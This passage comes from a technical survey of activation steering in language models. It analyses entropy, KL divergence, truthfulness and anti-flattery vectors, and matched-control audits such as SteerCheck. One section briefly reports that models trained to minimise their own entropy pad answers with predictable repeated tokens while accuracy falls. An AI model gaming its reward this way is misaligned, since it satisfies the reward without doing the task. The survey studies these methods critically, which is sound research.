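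*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applied the test to longer text, using models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. It compared the entropy of the models' generated text with their log loss on human text. In base models, entropy was too high and grew as the text got longer, because each slightly wrong token became part of the input for the next. Lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning had the same effect, and some of the largest tuned models had entropy that was too low.

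The formula above predicts that sharpening would help a model with excess entropy, but it applies only when entropy and log loss come from the same prompts. The temperature result doesn't contradict it, because in long generation the model's own text drifts away from human text. Sharpening can reduce that drift while making the model worse at predicting what a person would write. The short-answer version of the test is therefore easier to interpret for steering.

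### Low entropy as a goal

Low entropy often accompanies correct answers, but lowering it doesn't necessarily produce them. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-2 XL to complete English idioms and scored its uncertainty as minus the log of its top token's probability. A randomly chosen correct completion had lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 92 percent of the time. Brothers and colleagues point out that the score can't detect confident mistakes. The result also compares easy idioms with hard ones, and lowering the model's uncertainty about a hard idiom wouldn't teach it the correct ending.

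In *Controllable Mathematical Reasoning via Self-Optimizing Thought Vectors*, Li (2025) rewards low entropy during training. The method adds eight trainable vectors, intended to represent different reasoning strategies, to Gemma-2-9B and learns how strongly to use each one. The trained model scored 90.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 84.5 percent after ordinary supervised training. Li reports a correlation of −0.71 between entropy and outcomes and attributes the success to more focused thinking.

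This is weak evidence about output entropy. Li defines entropy over the choice among the eight vectors, not over the tokens the model might produce. With eight options, entropy can't exceed 2.08 nats, or 3 bits, so the reported averages of about 4.2 are impossible under that definition. Removing the thought vectors also lowered accuracy from 90.0 to 86.7 percent while entropy barely changed, from 4.221 to 4.227. If focus explained the higher accuracy, we would expect a larger change in entropy.

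Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case that lowering entropy can improve accuracy in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. Two of their methods train a model to lower its own entropy without showing it correct answers. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using low entropy as the only reward gave results comparable to reinforcement learning with 60,000 labelled examples on most mathematics and programming tests. They reason that a capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, so reinforcing its confident outputs should help.

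A third method leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the logits at each step to reduce entropy. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with lowering the temperature until entropy reached a target. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Sampling at temperature 0.1 | Always choosing the top token | Lower temperature to reach an entropy target | Adjusted logits |
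|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

The temperature method did better than the logit adjustment on two of the three models, so sharpening may account for much of the benefit. Neither method changes the top token at any step, so both would leave accuracy unchanged on a test with one-token answers scored by the most probable answer. They can affect a long solution because sampling sometimes selects a less likely token. Always choosing the top token is the limit of sharpening, but it helped less than either method. The gains therefore don't simply grow as entropy falls, and some may be due to chance.

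The success of the training methods also depended on what the model could already do. On Llama-3.1-8B they gave mixed results in mathematics, and they lowered scores on one set of problems from 22.4 percent to between 18.4 and 19.1 percent. When Qwen had to predict an individual's values, the best method raised accuracy only from 65.9 to 66.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that confidence was a poor guide to correctness in these cases.

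He and colleagues explain why this kind of training can succeed at first and then fail. They rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In their analysis, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, and each actual update moves part of the way there. Enough updates drive the majority answer towards certainty, whether it is right or wrong. In their main experiment, accuracy at first kept pace with that of training on the true answers, then fell while the model's agreement with itself continued to rise. Under methods that rewarded low entropy, the model often ended up padding its solutions with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict.

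Some of the early gains may have a cause other than lower entropy. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model only to raise its entropy, which improved its score on MATH500 by about 25 percentage points. If raising and lowering entropy can both help, another effect of the training, such as a change in how the model formats its answers, may explain part of both results. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation for the gains from lowering entropy, because *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements on a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data.

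### The case for preserving entropy

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) take the opposite view of low entropy in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*. They argue that good steering moves the output towards the intended concept while preserving, and sometimes widening, the model's range of options.

The experiments steered Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards nine concepts, including anger, London and weddings. Each run began with the prompt "I think" and produced 30 tokens. The steering vectors came either from contrasting prompts or from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into interpretable features. Each vector was applied at layer 12, either by adding it to the residual stream or by rotating the stream towards it without changing the stream's length. With 16 strengths, this makes 1,152 combinations. The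 reported total is 2,304 runs, which would fit if each combination was counted once for each of two judges.

The judges were two other language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-Flash-2.5. Each rated how well the text expressed the concept and how coherent it was, and the product of the two ratings was the steering score. Jafari and colleagues then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict this score from entropy, KL divergence and steering strength. On runs held out from training, it explained 47 percent of the variation (R²) in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 54 percent in Gemini's.

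These results show that measurements from inside the model can help predict how a judge will rate its text. They don't show how much entropy and KL contributed, because steering strength was also an input to the predictor. Strength alone may predict much of the rating, since very strong steering tends to make text incoherent. A comparison with a predictor that used only strength and the type of intervention would help isolate the contribution of entropy and KL.

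The paper measures entropy as the effective number of options, e^H, averaged over the generated tokens. In one successful example, which used rotation to steer the smaller model towards London, this number rose with steering strength. With addition, it showed no clear increase, and the best score was much lower, at 0.06 compared with 0.24 for rotation.

Two runs on the larger model show why entropy isn't enough even for this task. Both steered the model towards Christianity with the same vector, one by rotation at strength 100 and the other by addition at strength 260. Their entropy curves were nearly identical, but the first run scored 0.22 and the second 0.11. Jafari and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

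A different kind of KL divergence distinguished the two runs. Jafari and colleagues passed the steering vector through the model's output matrix to obtain a distribution q over tokens. They decoded the activations in the same way and measured how far they were from q before and after steering, rather than comparing the steered output with the unmodified output. Steering brought the activations closer to q in the better run but made no significant difference in the worse one.

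The disagreement with the entropy-minimising work arises partly because the tasks differ. There are many good ways to continue "I think", so a model that can no longer produce most of them has lost something useful. A mathematics problem usually has one correct final answer, so a good intervention may leave the model with fewer options. Jafari and colleagues' task has no correct answer, so they can't measure accuracy, correct-answer probability or calibration to compare with entropy. Their results therefore don't show that an intervention on reasoning should preserve entropy.

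Even for open-ended text, moving closer to q helps only up to a point, because q depends only on the vector and an output that matched it completely would have collapsed.

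## What does it mean when KL rises faster than accuracy?

As an intervention gets stronger, KL divergence eventually rises faster than accuracy, even if the intervention is good. At small strengths α, KL grows as α², while the accuracy gain over a large set of questions tends to grow in proportion to α. The accuracy gain is also limited because, if the logits move in a straight line, each question can change from wrong to right only once, while its output distribution keeps changing afterwards.

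A falling ratio of accuracy to KL is therefore not evidence of damage. To interpret it, we need to know how much improvement to expect from a given amount of KL.

### A benchmark for the gain per nat

Log loss is suitable for this because it is measured in nats, like KL. The benchmark below is a derivation from the earlier formulas, not a published standard. The reduction in log loss is αδ − KL, where δ is how much more, on average, a unit of strength raises the logits of the correct answers than those of the answers the model predicts. At small strengths KL is about ½α²V, with V the variance of the logit change per unit of strength, and the best strength is α* = δ/V. Substituting α*V for δ and dividing by KL gives

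r = (reduction in log loss) / KL ≈ 2α*/α − 1

The ratio r is 3 at half the best strength, 1 at the best strength and 0 at twice the best strength. Beyond that it is negative, and the model predicts the answers worse than it did without the intervention. Solving for α* gives

α* ≈ α(1 + r)/2

so a researcher can estimate the best strength from a run at a single strength. Both quantities must come from the same questions and the same candidate set. At very small strengths both are close to zero, which makes their ratio unreliable.

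Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to "yes" for every question, and "yes" is correct for half of them. An intervention lowers the logit of "yes" by the same amount for every question.

| Strength, relative to the best | Probability of "yes" | KL | Reduction in log loss | Gain per nat | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | – | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0153 | 3.1 | 50% |
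| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0201 | 0.0204 | 1.0 | tie |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.0811 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.1813 | −0.0596 | −0.3 | 50% |

Correcting the bias raises KL by 0.0201 nats and lowers the log loss by 0.0204. Pushing further, until "yes" has a probability of 0.4, quadruples the KL and cancels the improvement in log loss, because the model is now as biased towards "no" as it was towards "yes". Accuracy is no better at the end than at the start. The average correct-answer probability is 0.5 in every row, so the correction doesn't show up there either.

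The two values at the best strength differ slightly because the benchmark is an approximation. When the logits change linearly, the largest reduction in log loss exactly equals the KL in the opposite direction, KL(P_α‖P), which is 0.0204 here.

The ratio helps us choose a vector's strength, but it doesn't measure the vector's quality, because any vector that helps at all has a ratio of about 1 at its best strength, even if that strength is tiny and the benefit negligible. To compare vectors, we should look at each one's gain at its best strength, which is about δ²/(2V).

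### KL on the task and KL on unrelated text

The benchmark needs KL measured on the task, but many steering papers measure it on unrelated text, where a high value means something different.

An intervention cannot improve a model's answers on the task without producing some KL. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 in a two-way choice, raising it to 0.5 produces a KL of at least 0.37 nats, however good the vector is. A KL near zero would mean that the intervention had barely changed the model's answers.

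The intervention isn't meant to change the model's predictions on unrelated text. Since δ is probably close to zero there, almost all of the off-target KL turns into higher log loss.

Lowering the strength reduces both kinds of KL, but at small strengths it doesn't change their ratio. Each is ½α² times a variance, so

task KL / off-target KL ≈ V_task / V_off

and α cancels. If a vector disturbs unrelated text too much for the effect it has on the task, a lower strength won't make it more selective. The researcher needs a different vector or layer, or a rule that applies the vector only to relevant prompts.

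### The truthfulness experiments

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues tried to make the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answer TruthfulQA questions more truthfully. They trained a linear classifier for each attention head (one of the parallel units through which a layer draws information from earlier tokens) to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's output. The best classifier was right 83.3 percent of the time. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate classifiers, usually in the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

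Their main score was the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones, as judged by fine-tuned language models. As steering strength increased, this score rose and then fell. A strongly steered model often replied "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative.

They also compared several directions, choosing the best strength for each, and measured KL on ordinary web text.

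| Direction | Truthful × informative (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Random | 31.2 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Found without truth labels | 33.4 | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| Classifier's weights | 34.8 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 | 28.8 | 0.27 |

Dividing each gain in the main score by its KL gives a misleading comparison, because the gain per nat is highest at small strengths. The random direction barely moved the model, which raises its ratio to 35 points per nat and makes it look almost as efficient as the difference of means, at 44.

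Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give a formula that suggests a fairer comparison. If κ is the off-target KL, then κ ≈ ½α²vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information for unrelated prompts at the layer where the vector enters. Solving for α gives the change in a behaviour score s:

Δs ≈ αv·∇s ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Here ∇s is the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest. The last fraction depends on the direction of v but not on its length. For a fixed direction, the gain therefore grows as the square root of KL, and vectors with the same KL but different directions can have very different effects. Luo and colleagues set κ to about 0.1 nats for a vector intended to reduce flattery in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding the vector raised a score based on answer logits by 4.23, while subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90.

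Dividing the truthfulness gains by the square root of KL gives about 5 for the random direction, 12 for the one found without labels, 18 for the classifier's weights and 23 for the difference of means. This separates the random direction from the others much more clearly. The comparison is still rough because the formula assumes small strengths and the KL values have only two decimal places.

In other results from Li and colleagues, off-target KL varied widely while accuracy barely changed. They tried three ways of choosing which parts of the attention output to shift. Multiple-choice accuracy was 28.3, 28.7 and 28.8 percent, and KL was 0.08, 1.95 and 0.27, respectively.

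Fine-tuning raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6 to 47.1 percent with an off-target KL of only 0.01, but multiple-choice accuracy fell slightly, from 25.7 to 24.2 percent. The low KL is unsurprising, because the researchers alternated between training on the questions and on web text, the kind of text they used to measure KL. The model could change a lot on the task while its predictions on web text stayed nearly the same.

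The web-text measurements also support the expected link between off-target KL and log loss. With the difference of means, a KL of 0.27 came with a 0.25 rise in log loss. On Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, log loss rose by only about half the KL (0.73 against 1.41 for Vicuna). These models already predicted web text less well, so some of the change probably brought their predictions closer to the real text.

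### Similar KL, different gains

In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) changed the method by choosing attention heads with small neural networks instead of linear classifiers, and by averaging activations over several tokens instead of only the last one. They tested LLaMA-2-7B, though the caption of their results says it was the chat version. The table gives the model's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, with KL again measured on web text.

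| Intervention | Accuracy (%) | Gain in points | Off-target KL | Gain / √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.54 | – | 0 | – |
| Original method | 36.35 | 2.81 | 0.40 | 4 |
| New method | 50.19 | 16.65 | 0.43 | 25 |
| New method without the neural-network classifier | 42.96 | 9.42 | 0.25 | 19 |
| New method without averaging over tokens | 40.75 | 7.21 | 1.40 | 6 |

The original and new methods have nearly the same KL, but the new method's gain is almost six times as large. Removing token averaging from the new method more than triples its KL and cuts its gain by more than half. A reader couldn't pick out the best intervention from the KL column alone.

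Hoscilowicz and colleagues also plotted accuracy against KL for many combinations of strength and number of heads. Accuracy under the new method peaked at a KL of about 0.5. The KL at the peak depends on how much each vector disturbs web text relative to its effect on the task, so 0.5 is not a target for other interventions.

They concluded that KL should serve as a "sanity check". A very large value suggests the model may have lost some of its general ability, but they found it hard to say how large a value should cause concern. They also noted that a somewhat different output distribution might be a better one. They recommended testing general ability directly on varied benchmarks. Their own results support this view, although KL on web text still helps reveal damage that multiple-choice questions might miss.

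### KL as a limit

Azizi and colleagues cap KL at the 0.001 nats per token mentioned earlier. They built their vector for shortening written reasoning from 50 pairs of solutions, each with one in the model's usual wordy style and a concise version by GPT-4o. These are the results on MATH500.

| Model | Accuracy without vector (%) | Accuracy with vector (%) | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
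| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.8 | 89.0 | 3,984 | 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.2 | 89.2 | 3,554 | 2,353 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.8 | 94.2 | 4,508 | 2,222 |

On GSM8K, the vector shortened solutions by 46 to 67 percent and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

A budget of 0.001 can have such a large effect because it applies to every token. It allows a token with a probability of 0.5 to gain or lose only about 2 percentage points, but over an unmodified solution of 3,984 tokens it permits a total KL of about 4 nats. Many small increases in the probability of ending a line of thought can shorten a solution considerably.

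When Azizi and colleagues varied the strength on the Qwen model, accuracy held steady at first and then dropped sharply. Their calculated strength was close to the point where the drop began. This supports their KL budget of 0.001 for that vector and model, but doesn't establish it as a general limit. KL can still exceed the budget, because they use the median sensitivity of 50 sample activations, and about half of those are more sensitive than that. In practice their formula tends to overestimate KL, which leaves some margin.

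*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) adjusts the strength at each token instead. From a fixed list of strengths, it selects the largest one that keeps the KL for the next token below a threshold:

α = max{ a in the list : KL(P‖P_a) ≤ ε }

A KL cap intervenes less strongly on sensitive tokens and more strongly on insensitive ones. It measures KL directly rather than relying on an approximation, but it also blocks large corrections. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, no intervention could raise the right answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 in a two-way choice, because that requires 0.37 nats. A cap therefore suits an intervention that should change a model's style but not its answers, and is less suitable when the model is confidently wrong.

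A penalty is more flexible. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a separate vector at each position of a response, just before the output matrix, and adjust the vectors to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(P_α‖P)

An external scorer provides the reward, and λ is the penalty per nat of KL. The intervention can grow as long as the next nat of KL increases the reward by more than λ. The exact KL of a whole response is hard to optimise, because changing one token also changes the text that later predictions depend on. The method therefore replaces it with half the variance of the logit change, calculated once from the unmodified model.

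Entesari and colleagues tested this method on preference and programming tasks with models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. The method had the highest average reward in six of seven settings. They measured the reward of the best response found so far, so the result doesn't show how much a typical response improved. They also warn that for larger changes the variance formula can overestimate or underestimate the true KL.

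### KL as a veto

An extreme KL can show that an intervention has failed without anyone reading the output. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to swap one answer for another in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing a certain city, they suppressed internal features related to that state and amplified those related to another. The swap succeeded if the model's continuation named the other state's capital.

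This is task KL, and a successful swap needs a lot of it because the original answer has to become unlikely. The earlier finding that every success had a KL below 12 comes from these swaps. At 12 nats, the tokens the unmodified model expected have become, on geometric average, about 160,000 times less likely.

The threshold is based on 30 observations from state capitals, 19 of which had a KL below 12. If KL were unrelated to success, all seven successes would fall in that group about 2.5 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than this, because the researchers chose the threshold from the same data and the observations appear to include the same pairs of states at several intervention strengths.

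Birardi and Paulo also found that KL rose almost linearly as they increased the amplification from 5 to 20. A straight line fitted the results with an R² above 0.93 for eight of ten pairs. But each fit used only three strengths (5, 10 and 20), and a straight line fitted to an exactly quadratic curve at those points would have an R² of 0.98, so the fits can't show whether the relationship is linear. KL levelled off above a strength of about 50, and trying strengths of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses produced no new successes.

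They used the fitted lines to choose a weaker intervention when KL was too high. A line with slope a and intercept b reaches a KL of 12 at a strength of (12 − b)/a, and they reran the swap at 80 percent of that strength. For the swap from Indiana to Arkansas, a is 0.374 and b is 5.09, so the line reaches 12 at a strength of 18.5 and the rerun strength is 14. At a strength of 20, the model produced a meaningless fragment. At 5, where the fitted KL is about 7, it correctly named Little Rock. Keeping KL under 12 only avoids the worst failures, and the threshold has no obvious meaning for other tasks.

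### Getting the same effect for less KL

A better direction can reduce KL without weakening the intended effect. Suppose that a linear probe q measures a concept in the activations, so that a shift d raises the concept's score by qᵀd. The shift costs about ½dᵀFd in KL, where F is now the Fisher information for the current prompt. Among all shifts that raise the score by the same amount, the cheapest satisfies Fd = νq for some number ν. If F can be inverted, then

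d ∝ F⁻¹q

Adding q itself, as a simple method would, costs more by a factor of

(qᵀFq)(qᵀF⁻¹q) / (qᵀq)²

This factor is never below 1. In two dimensions, if F is 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, and q points equally along both, the factor is 11 × 1.1 / 4, or about 3. The better direction moves mostly along the less sensitive axis, where F is 1. If q lies along either axis, the factor is 1 and changing direction gains nothing.

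Park and colleagues apply this idea to the final vector before the output matrix. Their method, dual steering, takes many small steps and recalculates F after each one. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, F has almost no variation in some directions, so they add a small constant to keep the calculation stable.

They tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, with concepts such as changing "maintain" to "maintains" or English to French, and on an image model, with concepts such as changing a cat to a dog. At the same concept probability, dual steering usually disturbed other distinctions less than adding the probe did. In one example, the prompt ended with "US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

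Ordinary steering sometimes did well too. When the vector was the difference between average representations, steering often kept the total probability of the paired words nearly constant and caused little disturbance elsewhere. Even then, it could change the ranking of unrelated words.

In *FishBack*, Wang and colleagues extended the method to intermediate layers. They steered three models towards verb endings and past tenses, and compared two methods only when both reached the same concept probability on the same text. The table gives the median KL of each alternative divided by that of their method, so values above 1 favour theirs. The results for the two larger models cover early and middle layers.

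| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference from a single pair | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Same procedure without F | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five alternatives in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison without F isolates the benefit of the better direction. The simple difference of means still had the lower KL in about three cases out of ten. At the deepest layers tested on the two larger models, the advantage over the version without F was no longer statistically significant. The sensitivities in F were more even there, and the two-dimensional example suggests that this leaves less to gain. The method also takes a lot of computation, with a few hundred partial runs per case on the larger models.

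Both papers reduce a quantity they call off-target KL. They measure it on the same prompts they use to measure the concept, over the parts of the output that should stay the same, so it doesn't show what the intervention does to unrelated text. Wang and colleagues calculate it after removing the concept's words and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, while Park and colleagues keep the total probability of each pair of words in the calculation.

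The difference can be large. Suppose the combined probability of "walk" and "walks" falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while all other words gain in proportion. The KL in *FishBack* is zero because the other words' relative probabilities haven't changed. Under the definition used by Park and colleagues, it is 0.83 because most of the pair's probability has moved to other words.

These experiments changed word forms, languages and image subjects, not the correctness of answers. Using the same method to improve accuracy would require a probe whose score rises as an answer becomes more correct. If the probe responded to something else, such as the format of an answer, the method would change the format in the most efficient way.

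## Would any disturbance of the same size have done as well?

KL divergence, entropy and correct-answer probability measure the effect of one intervention, so they don't show whether a different intervention of the same size would have done as well. Some gains don't depend on the vector's direction. Suppose a researcher tests a vector on questions that the model always gets wrong. Any vector that changes some of the answers can only raise accuracy or leave it at zero. A disturbance that makes a model guess at random on four-option questions also moves its accuracy towards 25 percent, which raises the score of a model that started lower. In these cases, correct-answer probability can rise too, and the KL and entropy curves can be smooth.

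Researchers test whether the direction matters by comparing the vector with a matched control, which is another intervention of the same size. Size can mean length or KL divergence, and the control can be a random direction or one built from the same examples as the vector.

### Random directions of equal length

The simplest control is a random vector added at the same layer and token positions as the steering vector. The researcher draws each entry from a normal distribution, then rescales the vector to the steering vector's length. If the steering vector does better than many such random vectors, length alone doesn't explain its effect.

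A steering vector can easily beat a random vector of the same size. At small strengths, the change in a score depends on how well the vector lines up with the score's gradient, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, or 0.014 when d is 5,000. A steering vector whose cosine with the gradient is 0.15 would have more than ten times the typical effect of a random one, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

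*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested a vector that makes a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model explain things by analogy. The vector raised the main score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of equal length had no visible effect.

Random directions sometimes have a larger effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories, trying to change the share of plot events that alter relationships between characters. The model wrote 100 stories per condition at each steering strength. The table gives the change in that share from the unmodified model, in percentage points.

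| Strength | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

Neither of the 95 percent confidence intervals for the random direction included zero, so the choice of baseline matters. Compared with the random direction, adding the vector at strength 16 raised the share by 23.7 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.8 points. The upward effect is now larger.

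Jung and colleagues used a single random direction and only added it. Subtracting it should produce a rise if the fall came from that particular direction, but another fall if any disturbance makes such events rarer. Testing both signs of several random directions would separate these explanations.

Arbitrary interventions can also help on questions with correct answers, as the randomly amplified neurons did on GSM8K. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses ten example completions per task to learn a rule for setting the strength separately for each token and layer. With this rule, random directions averaged 72.4 percent over 11 tasks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 32.0 percent at a fixed strength. Directions from classifiers trained to detect each task's concept averaged 86.5 percent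 with learned strengths. On six tasks, including GSM8K and MMLU, random directions were competitive with the classifier directions.

These disturbances were trained too, because the rule has thousands of adjustable numbers in every layer. Training could learn when to push, but not in which direction. The result shows that a control needs the same tuning as the vector it is compared with. Comparing a vector that has learned strengths with a random direction that has a fixed strength would have credited the vector's direction with much of the effect of the learned strengths.

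### Flipped labels

A stricter control keeps the examples and randomises their labels. For each contrasting pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which member counts as positive. If d_i is the difference between the activations in pair i, the control is

v_flip = (1/n) Σ_i ε_i d_i

where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The researcher then rescales the result to the size of the original vector. This control uses the same texts, layer and method, so it tests whether consistent labels contribute anything beyond the kind of variation already present in the examples.

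It has a flaw, which is easiest to see if every d_i is the same vector m. Then v_flip is m times the average of the signs. That average is small when there are many pairs, but rescaling restores the original length, so nearly every control is either the tested vector or its exact opposite. About half the controls would therefore perform as well as the tested vector, however good it was.

Real differences vary, but the problem remains. Luo and colleagues derived an approximation for the spread of the cosines between flipped controls and the original vector. With u as the original vector scaled to length 1, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

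A = √(mean of (d_i·u)²) / √(mean of ‖d_i‖²)

The part of v_flip along u and the total length of v_flip both shrink as 1/√n, so their ratio stays the same and adding more pairs doesn't help. In 21 combinations of behaviour, Qwen model and layer, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

Averaging the effects of flipped controls can hide this, because the effects of controls that point with the vector cancel the effects of those that point against it. Raj found mean effects near zero for shuffled and KL-matched controls, so those means need to be read together with the spread of individual controls.

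### Equal KL and the SteerCheck audit

A random direction of the same length as the steering vector may disturb the output far less, as in the 2023 truthfulness experiments, which makes the comparison unfair. A researcher can instead adjust the strength of each direction until they all produce the same KL divergence on unrelated text.

SteerCheck, published by Luo and colleagues in August 2026, matched directions by KL when testing an anti-flattery vector on Qwen3-14B. They measured KL over 16 tokens on neutral prompts and adjusted each direction's strength until the KL was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. They never used the behaviour scores to set the strengths, so the matching couldn't favour directions that happened to work.

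The test compared the vector with 320 directions of each of three types: fully random, random within the eight main directions of variation in the activations, and flipped-label. It was preregistered, meaning its rules were fixed before anyone saw the results. To pass, the vector had to beat all three types on two measures, with p below 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons. The measures were the mean effect over 128 questions and the seventh-smallest effect, which guards against a vector that helps on average but does harm on some questions.

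The vector's mean effect on the logit score was 4.23.

| Control | 95th percentile of mean effects | Controls at or above 4.23 | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosines with the vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Flipped labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

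The vector passed the mean test against two types of control but failed against the third, flipped labels. It failed the second measure against all three types because the seventh-smallest effect was −1.50, which means that at least seven questions moved that far or further in the wrong direction. The preregistered verdict was therefore negative, although Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would pass the second measure with only 128 questions.

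The cosines in the table come from a later analysis that was not preregistered. Luo and colleagues had saved the random seed, so they could reconstruct all 960 control directions exactly and compare each with the steering vector. The four flipped controls that outperformed the vector were close copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The p-value is still valid if the two orders within each pair are interchangeable when the labels don't matter, and Luo and colleagues left the verdict unchanged. But because those four controls were so similar to the vector, their better results are poor evidence that the labels were irrelevant.

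The replay also shows that the random control establishes little. All 960 directions are grouped by their cosine with the vector, and the mean effects for selected groups are shown below.

| Cosine with the vector | Mean effect | Share of the vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 1.00 | 4.23 | 100% |

A direction whose cosine with the steering vector was 0.3 had almost three-quarters of the vector's effect, so a vector can easily beat random directions without being the right one. Comparing directions at equal KL may explain part of this. Suppose that the sensitivity vᵀFv is 10 for the steering vector and 1 for a perpendicular direction mixed with it, with no interaction between them. A mixture with a cosine of 0.3 then has a sensitivity of 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 1 = 1.81, so it must be √(10/1.81) = 2.35 times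 as long to reach the same KL. If only the steering vector's component affects the score, the mixture has 0.3 × 2.35, or 71 percent, of the full effect.

Even the fully random directions had a mean effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the vector's. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so effects proportional to α should average out to nearly zero. The mean must therefore come almost entirely from effects that stay the same when the direction reverses. In this experiment, disturbance alone tended to raise the score. This would happen if the model leaned towards flattery and disturbance weakened that preference.

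This profile covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. Luo and colleagues checked that a vector could pass their test at all, using 512 questions and 999 controls of each type. A vector for continuing English text in French passed on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. None of these three results held when the test's assumptions were slightly relaxed.

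Results were equally mixed on new data, a set of 1,024 questions based on fact-checking claims. Anti-flattery vectors reliably raised the logit score on Qwen but not on DeepSeek or a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and they didn't reliably improve accuracy on any of the three.

A further test used 64 science facts, each in one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vector raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that it made the model contradict the user whether or not the user was right. In free-form responses rated by people, however, DeepSeek with the vector stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, without a clear loss for users who were right. Qwen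 showed no reliable gain.

No matched control could have revealed the tendency to contradict users, because a vector for contradiction also raises this score much more than a random one does. A direct test is to reverse the situation so that contradicting the user gives the wrong answer.

### Controls for confidence and answer bias

Two other controls take less compute because they need only the unmodified model's logits. The first is the earlier test for sharpening, which changes the unmodified model's temperature until its entropy matches the steered model's. In the four-answer example, steering raised the correct answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.50 and lowered the entropy. A temperature of 0.64 lowers the entropy by the same amount but raises the correct answer's probability to only 0.305, so added confidence explains almost none of the gain.

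Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison with a lower temperature, but their method adjusted the logits directly, so the result isn't evidence about steering vectors.

The other control adds a constant b_x to the logit of each answer x, using the same constants for every question:

P_b(x) ∝ P(x) exp(b_x)

The researcher fits the constants separately for the unmodified and steered models, minimizing log loss on questions outside the test set, and then compares the two models on the test questions. If the steered model's advantage disappears, the vector had only corrected a preference for certain answers. In the "wolf" example, one constant reproduces the whole rise in accuracy.

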